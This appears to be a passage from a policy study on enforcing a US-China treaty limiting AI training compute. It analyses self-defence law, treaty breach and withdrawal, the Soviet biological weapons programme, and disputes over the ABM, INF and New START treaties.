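The book's draft has nearly the same article. In both, a party may skip the second step in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". That exception could easily become the usual practice, since a great power's training run might last four weeks or less and sanctions usually take much longer to work. An accused permanent member would veto the appeal to the Security Council.

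The veto that protects a violator from a complaint also protects a reckless enforcer from review afterwards. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre on false evidence, China could bring the matter to a Council of two, but the United States could block any finding against itself. Under the book's draft, a majority could condemn the attack, which might make an enforcer more careful about its evidence.

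Both drafts also have the parties promise not to treat measured Protective Actions as provocation or answer them with reprisals or sanctions. This covers only actions that meet the article's conditions, so a country under attack could claim that the promise did not apply because the evidence was false or the force excessive. If the country had already left the agreement, the promise would no longer bind it. Scher and colleagues think that spelling out when force is acceptable strengthens deterrence by setting clear expectations. That may be true before an attack, but it is hard to imagine a government telling its public after a missile strike that it had agreed not to treat the strike as provocation.

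### Is it self-defence?

The drafts base Protective Actions on the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and say that the speed of AI may require countries to act pre-emptively. The article preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, so the drafts depend on a broader reading of the article.

Some lawyers argue that the UN Charter preserved an older right to act against an attack that has not yet begun but is imminent. The usual test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that such an act required a necessity that was, in Forcese's paraphrase in *Trigger*, "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Even this right would not cover most compute violations.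 A country that discovered a training run three weeks from completion would have time to deliberate, and the finished model might not be dangerous.

The closest precedent also goes against the drafts. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it could produce material for a weapon, and called the bombing self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues cite later cases, including Stuxnet and the June 2025 strikes on Iran. These show that states are willing to attack weapons programmes, but they do not settle whether the law allows it.

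The best argument for the drafts' position is that superintelligence does not fit the older cases. If it could kill everyone, waiting until an attack was imminent would mean waiting too long. But MIRI worries most about a loss of control, which the violator would not intend. Self-defence in this sense would allow one country to bomb another for taking a risk, based on the attacker's own estimate of that risk. A government that rejected the estimate would see the attack as ordinary aggression.

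Consent might provide a better legal basis. A government can lawfully allow foreign troops to use force on its territory, and some lawyers think it can agree to this in advance. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. When the Union planned to send 5,000 troops to Burundi in late 2015, Burundi's government objected, and the other heads of state dropped the plan. If advance consent was not enough to get troops into Burundi, it would be unwise to rely on it against China or the United States.

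### Breach and withdrawal

The injured power could also respond by ceasing to meet its own obligations. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this in response to a material breach, which Article 60 defines as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A large prohibited training run would clearly qualify. The United States has not ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law, and China is a party.

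In a treaty between two countries, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part. In a treaty with many members, the rest can, by unanimous agreement, expel the violator or end the treaty. A single member can suspend its obligations if the breach "radically changes" every member's position. This rule fits arms control well. If China broke the compute limit, the United States could probably restart its large training runs lawfully without waiting for anyone else.

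The American government would have reasons to be cautious about suspending the agreement. If it suspended the whole agreement, it would lose its right to inspect Chinese data centres just when it most needed to know what was in them, so it would do better to suspend only the training limits. The Convention also requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. And without a ruling, a government that merely wanted to race could accuse its rival of a material breach and claim the right to suspend the agreement too.

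A power can also leave without breaking the agreement. Under Article XV of both drafts, a party may withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Nuclear treaties have long used this formula, and the United States relied on it to leave the ABM and INF treaties. The duty to give up large clusters during the notice period goes beyond anything Scher and colleagues could easily find in earlier treaties. A country that left with its chips would breach that duty, but it would be outside the agreement before the dispute was settled.

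North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how long such an argument can last. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended the announcement one day before it took effect, and in 2003 claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not solve the problem. Finke notes that the Vienna Convention sometimes lets a party leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances, such as an outside country suddenly gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. He also argues that a government with no lawful way out is more likely to cheat. This seems right, and is a good reason to allow withdrawal even though the clause helps a government that wants to race.

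Scher and colleagues suggest ways to make leaving the agreement harder that do not depend on a verdict. The two powers could install kill switches in each other's clusters, require approval from several countries for chips to keep working, or place important equipment in third countries. Whoever used a kill switch would be deciding alone that the other side had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues left these measures out of their draft to keep it simple.

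### What a finding could still do

A ruling can help other governments act against the violator, though it cannot force the violator to stop. International law allows a wronged country to respond with measures that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending trade commitments, provided they are proportionate and do not involve force. It is less clear whether third countries may do the same on its behalf. A formal finding that the violation harmed every party to the agreement would strengthen their case for doing so, and would help ministers justify the cost of these measures to their parliaments and companies.

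The South China Sea award has had some of this effect. China ignored most of it, but in 2020 the United States aligned its official position on China's claims with the ruling, and other governments have cited it in their protests. But a finding is not always necessary. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and vetoed a Security Council resolution against the invasion, the United States, the European Union and several other countries imposed sanctions without waiting for a court, because the invasion was visible to everyone.

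Evidence of a secret data centre would probably come from the rival's intelligence services. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented American intelligence on Iraq's weapons to the Security Council, and much of it turned out to be wrong. Governments would remember this if Washington accused China of hiding 100,000 chips, and they would have at least as much reason to doubt an accusation from Beijing. They would find neutral inspectors who had seen the chips much more convincing.

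An international body can find that a country broke an agreement even when a great power objects. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN team that was investigating who had used chemical weapons in Syria, Russia's ally. The following year the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to give the task to the treaty's own organisation, whose investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. This was a small penalty for a weak country, but the finding was public and Russia could not block it.

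The MIRI draft could adopt this idea without giving up the veto over penalties. Under the current text, each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, and it is unclear whether a factual report counts as a decision. The two powers could agree in advance that the technical body would automatically publish certain facts, such as the expulsion of inspectors or the disappearance of registered chips. Other governments would still have to decide how to respond.

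## What did the Soviet Union pay for its secret biological weapons programme?

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the day it took effect in March 1975, and was still breaking it when the Soviet state collapsed at the end of 1991. The convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. From late 1989 the United States and Britain had a witness from inside the Soviet programme. They knew that a nuclear-armed permanent member of the Security Council was cheating and had to decide how to respond, as one great power would if another broke compute limits.

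### A treaty without inspectors

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere, with on-site inspections and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions from the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014), a summary for Congress of the history that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published in 2012.

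The treaty also left the line between legal and illegal work vague. Article I forbids germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine, and the text sets no numerical limit on the amount.

A government that suspects cheating can consult the accused country or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The Soviet Union had a veto there, and the United States never complained about it there. Only Russia has used the article. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine, without credible evidence, of running weapons laboratories, and the Council rejected its request for an inquiry.

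Members of the convention negotiated over inspections from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheaters and expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. That September the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb to study defences against it. Some American officials thought the project might break the convention.

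### Behind a civilian front

At the end of 1971, just over three months before Soviet diplomats signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. Its scientists used new genetic engineering techniques to make bacteria and viruses more useful as weapons.

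Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites across Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, as well as a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them. Seven or eight of the plants were reserve factories that together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order to prepare for war. Actual stocks were smaller and consisted of older strains without genetic modification. In compute-limit terms, the Soviet Union had kept its breakout time under a year.

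Estimates differ most on how the weapons would have reached their targets. The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)* retells the account of Ken Alibek, formerly Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. He described tons of powdered anthrax made every year for ballistic missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. He concluded that the Soviet military had bombs and spray tanks for medium-range aircraft, which could reach Europe, China and Alaska but not the rest of the United States.

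The leadership's reasons for taking the risk are uncertain because the key documents remain secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) attributes much of the decision to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology lagged behind the West, and Ovchinnikov seems to have realised that generals would pay for it to catch up if he promised them weapons. Several of his former colleagues thought he cared little about the weapons. AI researchers who wanted more computing power than a limit allowed could make the same appeal to their own military.

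Soviet officials also distrusted the American decision to disarm. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the programme that the United States was still working on biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same.

The FBI and the US Army had encouraged this belief. Until mid-1971 they used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports that a secret American programme continued. The 2012 history suggested that these reports may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that he did not think they had affected the decision to violate the treaty. Alibekov later wrote that he stopped believing in the American programme only after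 he visited its abandoned sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991.

### Thirteen years of arguing about Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 maintenance workers at Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter in a vent. Anthrax spores escaped and killed at least 68 people. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces how the news reached the West. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a brief report that October. American analysts then went back to satellite images from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound.

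The US embassy in Moscow asked for an explanation in March 1980. Soviet officials replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals, and the state news agency accused Washington of inventing a germ-weapons story to speed up the arms race. The Soviet government kept to this account for more than a decade and refused to let foreign investigators into the city.

The tainted-meat story was false, but it was plausible enough to divide Western experts. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region, and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. The CIA consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, and he doubted that a leak had caused the deaths. In 1989 he told a Senate committee that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

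An unrelated accusation had also damaged American credibility. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration said that Soviet allies were spraying a toxin it called "yellow rain" on people in Southeast Asia, but scientists, including Meselson, found that the evidence did not support this. Roberts writes that many friendly governments concluded from the episode that they could not trust Washington's evidence. Many people therefore had reason to discount the administration's formal accusation in 1984 that the Soviet Union was running an offensive biological weapons programme, even though it was true.

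Meselson changed his mind after Russia let him investigate. He led teams to the city in 1992 and 1993, where they examined tissue from the victims and mapped where each had been when the spores escaped. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (*Science*, 1994), he and his colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind.

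Even this did not prove a violation. Meselson estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped, which could have come from defensive research that the convention allows. American analysts thought it must have been pounds. Only people who had worked in the programme could settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and Alibekov said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

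A compute limit would largely avoid this problem, because a run above the limit is a violation whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still need access to the cluster, and the Soviet government never let outsiders into Compound 19.

### A defector and fifteen protests

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in late October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he described a programme ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated.

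His account quickly reached Washington. President George H. W. Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta on 2 and 3 December but did not mention it. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Kremlin papers to reconstruct what followed. On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of arms production, sent Gorbachev a selective account of the programme. On 17 May the US Secretary of State, James Baker, handed his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on the subject during a drive to a monastery. Bush raised the matter with Gorbachev in private at Camp David on 2 June.

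In August, Shevardnadze answered for the Soviet side, telling Baker "We have no biological weapons" from notes that officials had drafted in Zaikov's office. By Leitenberg's count, senior American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, but Leitenberg concludes from Politburo documents that he knew about it.

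The protests did lead to some access. In January 1991 American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites for the first time, and left more suspicious than when they arrived. Work on the weapons continued after the visits.

About 200 days passed between Pasechnik's defection and the ambassadors' protest. A violator with 100,000 H100s could complete six training runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. Governments that feared such a run would presumably move faster, but they would still have to debrief their source, convince their allies and agree on what to ask for.

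### What Washington and London were protecting

Neither government made Pasechnik's evidence public or attached a penalty to its protests. Their reasons mostly have to be inferred from other events at the time. Bush and Gorbachev met at Malta less than a month after the Berlin Wall fell, and Hoffman notes that they had pressing business there, including the future of Germany and Gorbachev's waning power at home.

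Western leaders wanted a great deal from Gorbachev over the next eighteen months. On 31 May 1990, two days before the conversation at Camp David, he accepted that a united Germany could choose its own alliance, which meant NATO. In November he signed a treaty that required large cuts in Soviet conventional forces in Europe, and the Soviet Union voted in the Security Council to authorise force against Iraq. He and Bush signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991. A public accusation would probably have made the US Senate less likely to approve the new treaties, and would have weakened Gorbachev against the Soviet hardliners whom the West feared more. Western leaders were therefore reluctant to make one, as Iklé had predicted in 1961.

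The United States had means of pressure that it did not use. Bush signed a trade agreement with Gorbachev on 1 June 1990 but would not send it to Congress until the Soviet Union passed a freer emigration law. He set no such condition on germ weapons. That December he approved up to a billion dollars in loan guarantees so that the Soviet Union could buy American food. Washington had recently been much firmer over a smaller breach, refusing to sign START until Moscow agreed to tear down a radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated a nuclear treaty.

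This restraint is easy to defend. The weapons could barely reach American territory, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter their use. Ending the division of Europe peacefully mattered more to Washington than ending Biopreparat sooner. But any two great powers have important business with each other, so a government that found a violation could usually make a similar argument for waiting.

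### What ended most of the programme

Boris Yeltsin took over in Moscow when the Soviet Union dissolved. He had been Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about the deaths there. In February 1992 he told Bush that the American accusations were true. He banned the programme by decree on 11 April and admitted its existence in a newspaper interview on 27 May, saying that some of his experts had tried to keep the truth from him.

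The defectors, outside pressure and the Soviet collapse all contributed to Yeltsin's admission, though not equally. The Politburo had discussed destroying the weapons stockpiles since November 1986, well before Pasechnik defected, but it meant to keep the rest of the programme. Destruction apparently began only in late 1989. Fear of exposure may have hastened it, but that is a guess based on the timing.

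The defectors made denial harder. Western officials could name institutes and ask to visit them, and Yeltsin knew that Bush already had much of the story. Yet Gorbachev's government faced the same evidence for fifteen months and kept denying the programme. After that, both the government and its finances changed. Biopreparat lost more than half of its scientists after 1991, and its anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, which could have made an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days, now belonged to independent Kazakhstan.

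Western governments then found paying for change much easier than demanding it had been. American and European programmes funded civilian work at Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, and in return outsiders could visit and confirm what the scientists were doing. The Ministry of Defence kept its three main laboratories closed.

In September 1992, after more defectors reported that work was continuing, the United States, Britain and Russia signed an agreement to open the military sites as well. The three governments exchanged visits to other sites, and Russian inspectors toured American pharmaceutical plants. The talks about the military laboratories made no progress and ended in 1996. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for stalling and Yeltsin for losing interest, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton. Clinton also had other matters to settle with Moscow, such as returning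 the Soviet nuclear weapons left in Ukraine to Russia.

The Soviet collapse was therefore probably decisive in opening the civilian half of the programme, and the defectors and protests helped the West make use of it. Outside pressure alone has never opened the military half.

### Russia and China today

The U.S. State Department (2025) judges that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme, and that it "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet one. Its unclassified report cites false or incomplete declarations and an expensive renovation at a military institute near Moscow that once turned viruses into weapons, but it describes no weapon. Russian officials now deny that even the Soviet programme was offensive.

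American and Russian officials did not discuss the matter in 2024. On 1 May that year, the United States sanctioned three Russian government bodies, four companies and a few of their suppliers over chemical and biological weapons. Russia was already under far heavier sanctions for invading Ukraine, so these could not have added much.

The same report also covers China. American officials believe that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If so, it kept violating the convention for several years after joining in 1984. They have no information showing that China destroyed what remained of the programme. They have raised concerns about Chinese compliance since 1993, and their stated response is to keep monitoring and reporting.

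Outsiders still cannot inspect Russian laboratories for themselves. In October 2026 a technician at a plague research institute in Siberia died of pneumonia, and the authorities quarantined more than 200 people. Callaway's *Death in Siberia lab sparks plague fears* reports that Russian officials found no infection related to her work, and there is no evidence of a connection with weapons. But the American government could only ask Moscow for information, as it had after Sverdlovsk.

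### Was the penalty ever tried?

A serious objection to drawing any lesson from this case for compute limits is that the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and no government seriously tried to penalise the Soviet Union for violating it. The failure of an unenforced ban does not show that enforcement fails, and a compute agreement with monitored chips and agreed penalties would be a different kind of treaty.

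The lack of inspectors explains the long argument over Sverdlovsk, but not what happened after October 1989, when the Americans and British no longer had any real doubt that the Soviet Union was cheating on a large scale. Inspectors could have told them this fifteen years earlier, but the Soviet Union was stronger then and would have been harder to punish.

The point about penalties is correct and limits what the case can show, since nobody knows whether Gorbachev would have closed the programme if Bush had withheld the food credits and published Pasechnik's evidence. The case does bear on the chance that governments penalise a great power once they have caught it (e in the earlier formula). There is no sign that any government imposed a sanction on the Soviet Union for its germ weapons between 1975 and 1991.

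That chance might be higher for AI. Bush could set the issue of Soviet germ weapons aside because nuclear deterrence still protected the United States. A president who believed that a Chinese training run might end in human extinction could not reason that way, but one who mainly worried about losing the lead to China might well behave as Bush did.

Conditions in 1990 were also unusually good for an enforcer. The Soviet Union was short of food, losing its allies, and asking its main rival for credit. Neither the United States nor China depends nearly as much on the other's goodwill.

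## What happened when violations of nuclear arms treaties were found?

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow set limits that satellites could check, and the later ones added data exchanges and inspections. Each also had a commission where the two governments could raise suspicions, but none created a body that could rule on a violation or punish it. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that each government judged the other's compliance for itself and could leave the treaty if talks failed. The United States and China would be in much the same position under the MIRI draft, because each would have a veto.

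### A radar in the wrong place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. A country could stockpile interceptor missiles in secret, but the large radars needed to track incoming warheads took five to seven years to build and were impossible to hide. The negotiators therefore focused on the radars, and allowed each side to build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory and facing outward, where they would be of little use for guiding interceptors.

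In July 1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast, across Soviet territory. One of its two main buildings was about 80 metres tall. According to a 2021 study from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control, analysts believed that work had started in 1981 or 1982. American satellites had therefore missed the construction for a year or more, probably because nobody had a reason to search that region.

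The United States raised the radar in the treaty's commission the same year. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later he dropped the qualification. The Soviet Union replied that the radar would track satellites, which the treaty allowed. Three members of Congress visited the site in 1987 and were not persuaded, and Soviet delegates eventually conceded in the commission that the radar would track satellites poorly.

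The defence minister and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk for the radar to save money, according to two former Soviet officials whose account appears in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). A permitted site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had harsh weather and no infrastructure for construction.

The radar would have closed the last gap in the Soviet early-warning network, but Podvig and Woolf doubt it could have helped shoot anything down. The accusation was also politically useful to Reagan, who in March 1983 had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a nationwide missile defence that the treaty would not have allowed. Moscow countered that new American radars in Greenland and England also broke the treaty. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit, but the Soviet Union gained nothing from it.

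### Why Moscow gave way

American complaints achieved little for five years. The United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), issued on 31 August, repeated that Washington could not conclude the START treaty while the radar stood. The United States also said it would have to consider declaring a material breach of the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union halted construction that October. In September 1989 Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush, promising to dismantle the radar without conditions.

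On 23 October Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had "directly and openly violated" the treaty. American officials saw evidence that demolition had begun in May 1990, and the two countries signed START the next year.

American officials and their critics disagree about why the Soviet Union gave way. The official US compliance report for 1990, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, credited an "uncompromising demand for strict adherence". Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study from the same think tank, says that it gave way because Soviet politics had changed and that American pressure had little to do with it.

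A change of leader was not enough by itself. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and defended the radar for more than four years. He also never admitted to the Biopreparat programme, and in that case the United States had not made any treaty conditional on his answer.

American pressure was not enough either. The United States signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with Gorbachev in December 1987, and the Senate approved it the following May, while the Krasnoyarsk radar was still standing. The threat to declare a material breach was also weaker than it sounded. Powell warned Reagan in July 1988, in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, that his advisers were split over declaring one. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 January 1989, two days before leaving office, that there was no time left to do so.

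In the same speech, Shevardnadze said that dismantling the radar would save the ABM Treaty, open the way to START and let Moscow press its complaint about the radars in Greenland and England (*Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, Los Angeles Times, 1989). Stefanovich (2020) also thinks a main Soviet aim was to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, since leaving it would have cleared the way for SDI. The pressure seems to have worked because Gorbachev wanted both the ABM Treaty and START, and Washington could refuse him either. It also helped that he was giving up very little, as the radar was unfinished and in the wrong place.

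The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from September 1988 records Soviet Foreign Minister Shevardnadze's offer to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for an agreed period. The Americans would not promise that. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie's memo to the Secretary of State that month, suggested a joint statement expressing satisfaction with the treaty instead. It also proposed letting Moscow keep the power supply and support buildings if it destroyed both antennas and the buildings that held them.

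Nitze and Timbie wanted to end the violation and restore the original breakout time, so that rebuilding the radar would take as long as the negotiators had assumed in 1972. A government that only stopped a prohibited training run would not meet this standard, because it could start again on the same chips the next day.

### The United States leaves the ABM Treaty

The treaty that Gorbachev had tried to save lasted another twelve years. On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. He used the treaty's withdrawal clause and did not accuse Russia of a violation. He argued that the United States needed defences against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states. Even if Washington had accepted the ten-year promise to stay that Gorbachev proposed at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, it would have expired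 before Bush took office.

The United States had already stretched the ABM Treaty while it was still a member. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a "broad" interpretation that would have let it develop and test defences based on new technology. The Soviet Union objected, but according to Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, it was mainly the US Senate that defeated the interpretation, because senators did not want presidents to reinterpret treaties without their consent. Podvig doubts that Moscow could have defeated it alone.

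The Clinton administration made a similar move, and nobody stopped it. In 1993 a Pentagon review concluded that testing THAAD, a defence against shorter-range missiles, would not comply with the treaty as officials then understood it. The United States asked Russia to negotiate a clearer line between permitted and prohibited systems. When the talks stalled, the United States declared in January 1995 that THAAD complied, and it tested the system that April. Podvig writes that Russia could only complain of "ungentlemanly behavior". An American or Chinese government could treat a compute limit the same way, by deciding that a new training method did not count towards the FLOP ceiling.

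Moscow had also warned that leaving the ABM Treaty would endanger other agreements, declaring when it signed START in 1991 that START would be viable only if both sides kept to the ABM Treaty. When Bush withdrew, President Putin called the decision a mistake but did fairly little. On 14 June 2002, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a later treaty that had never taken effect. It stayed in the original START, and that May it had signed a new agreement with Bush limiting each side to 2,200 deployed long-range warheads.

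Dodge cites that agreement as evidence against those who predicted that missile defences would cause an arms race. But in 2018 Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and blamed the American withdrawal for them, though Russia might have built them anyway.

Stefanovich points out that the withdrawal was legal, so Russia had no violation to complain about, but says it damaged confidence in American commitments. The United States faced no real penalty for leaving and was free of the limit six months after giving notice.

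### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 and continued to inspect each other's sites until 2001. After that, each side had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence.

In 2013 the United States privately told Russia that it suspected a violation, and in July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of testing a prohibited cruise missile. American officials said that Russia had tested the missile from a fixed launcher at more than 500 kilometres and then from a mobile launcher at shorter distances. The treaty allowed the longer tests if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, but Russia could not then put the same missile on a mobile land launcher. The accusation therefore depended on showing that both sets of tests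 used the same missile.

Podvig and Woolf believe that the United States had convincing evidence that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, but it shared the evidence only with some NATO allies. The United States did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017 or describe the tests until November 2018. Russia denied the violation and said it could not answer a charge without details, although Podvig and Woolf think it knew which missile the Americans meant.

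Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its armed drones and the missiles it used as targets in defence tests. Russia's most serious complaint was about the Mk-41 launchers at an American missile-defence site in Romania. Ships use the same type of launcher to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Russia argued that the launchers on land could fire them too. The United States said that none of this broke the treaty.

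President Obama wrote to Putin in 2014 to propose talks. He wanted Russia to admit the violation and correct it, but the treaty's commission did not discuss the dispute until late 2016. In December 2017, the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies involved with the missile and started research on an American equivalent. Neither measure changed the position of Russia, which was already under sanctions over Ukraine. According to Dodge, the State Department's 2018 report showed that Russia had expanded its prohibited activities since the accusation became public.

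The United States declared a material breach in December 2018. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher and claimed a maximum range of 480 kilometres, but observers could not verify the range by looking at the canister. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal on 2 February, and the treaty ended on 2 August, about six years after the first private US complaint. Sixteen days later the United States fired a Tomahawk from a ground launcher that used an Mk-41. The Pentagon said this was a different system from the one in Romania, but Russia took the test as confirmation of its complaint about the Romanian launchers.

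Some Obama officials understood that no new nuclear agreement would win enough support at home while Russia was violating the INF Treaty. The United States had set a similar condition for START in 1988, during the radar dispute. Gorbachev wanted a new treaty badly enough to meet that condition, but Putin's government would not seriously discuss one.

Russia may never have wanted the INF Treaty much. Arms Control Wonk speculates that Russian generals wanted to recover what Gorbachev had given away. The United States had its own reason to leave, since the treaty did not bind China, which had built a large force of missiles in the prohibited range. A compute agreement that left out an important AI power could give its members a similar reason to leave.

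In 2019 Putin promised not to deploy the banned types of missile in any region until the United States did so there, and he invited NATO to make a similar promise. NATO refused because it believed the 9M729 was already in service. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia's foreign ministry announced the end of its moratorium on deployment on 4 August 2025, citing American deployments of similar missiles, including one in the Philippines. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. If they are right, the American accusation was correct, but Russia had been legally free to use the missile since 2019.

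### New START's last three years

New START took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. The State Department formally found Russia in violation in January 2023.

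This accusation was about verification, not about Russia having too many weapons. Bonnie Jenkins, the senior State Department official for arms control, said "we're not seeing any evidence that Russia is in noncompliance". Dodge replies that such evidence would have been hard to find once Russia had shut the inspectors out.

On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, blaming American support for Ukraine. The treaty has no provision for suspension, but Russia said it would continue to observe the numerical limits. In response, the United States had by June stopped sending Russia data and notices about its forces and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, but it stayed within the limits.

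Dodge contrasts this with the State Department's promise to senators, before they approved the treaty, that any Russian leader who considered cheating would know the United States could quickly load many more warheads onto its missiles and bombers. The United States never did so. There was a reasonable case for restraint, since adding warheads would have broken the only part of the treaty that Russia still seemed to be observing. In January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times during 2024, but not on a large scale.

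In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The United States never formally accepted, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump called it a bad deal and said he wanted a better treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) later published a collection with a chapter headed "Trump Made the Right Decision". A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Either government can now abandon those limits without breaking any agreement, and neither has inspectors in the other's bases. In August 2026 Dodge still treated a successor treaty as an open question.

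### The usual remedy

| Dispute | Accusation | Response | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | Soviet radar in a forbidden place | US refused to conclude START | Six years from discovery to Soviet promise | Soviet Union dismantled the radar |
| ABM Treaty | None | Russia gave up START II | Six months from notice to exit | Treaty ended |
| INF Treaty | Russian missile with a prohibited range | Talks, export restrictions, then US withdrawal | Six years from first complaint to exit | Treaty ended and Russia kept the missile |
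| New START | Russia refused inspections | US withheld its own data and inspections | Three years from US finding to expiry | Inspections never resumed |

Apart from the radar case, governments usually responded to a violation by abandoning the same obligation or a related one. In 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer observe SALT II, an unratified treaty he accused the Soviet Union of violating. Such a response frees the injured country from a limit its rival is ignoring but does not bring the rival back into compliance. When the United States left the INF Treaty, for example, Russia's missile was no longer prohibited.

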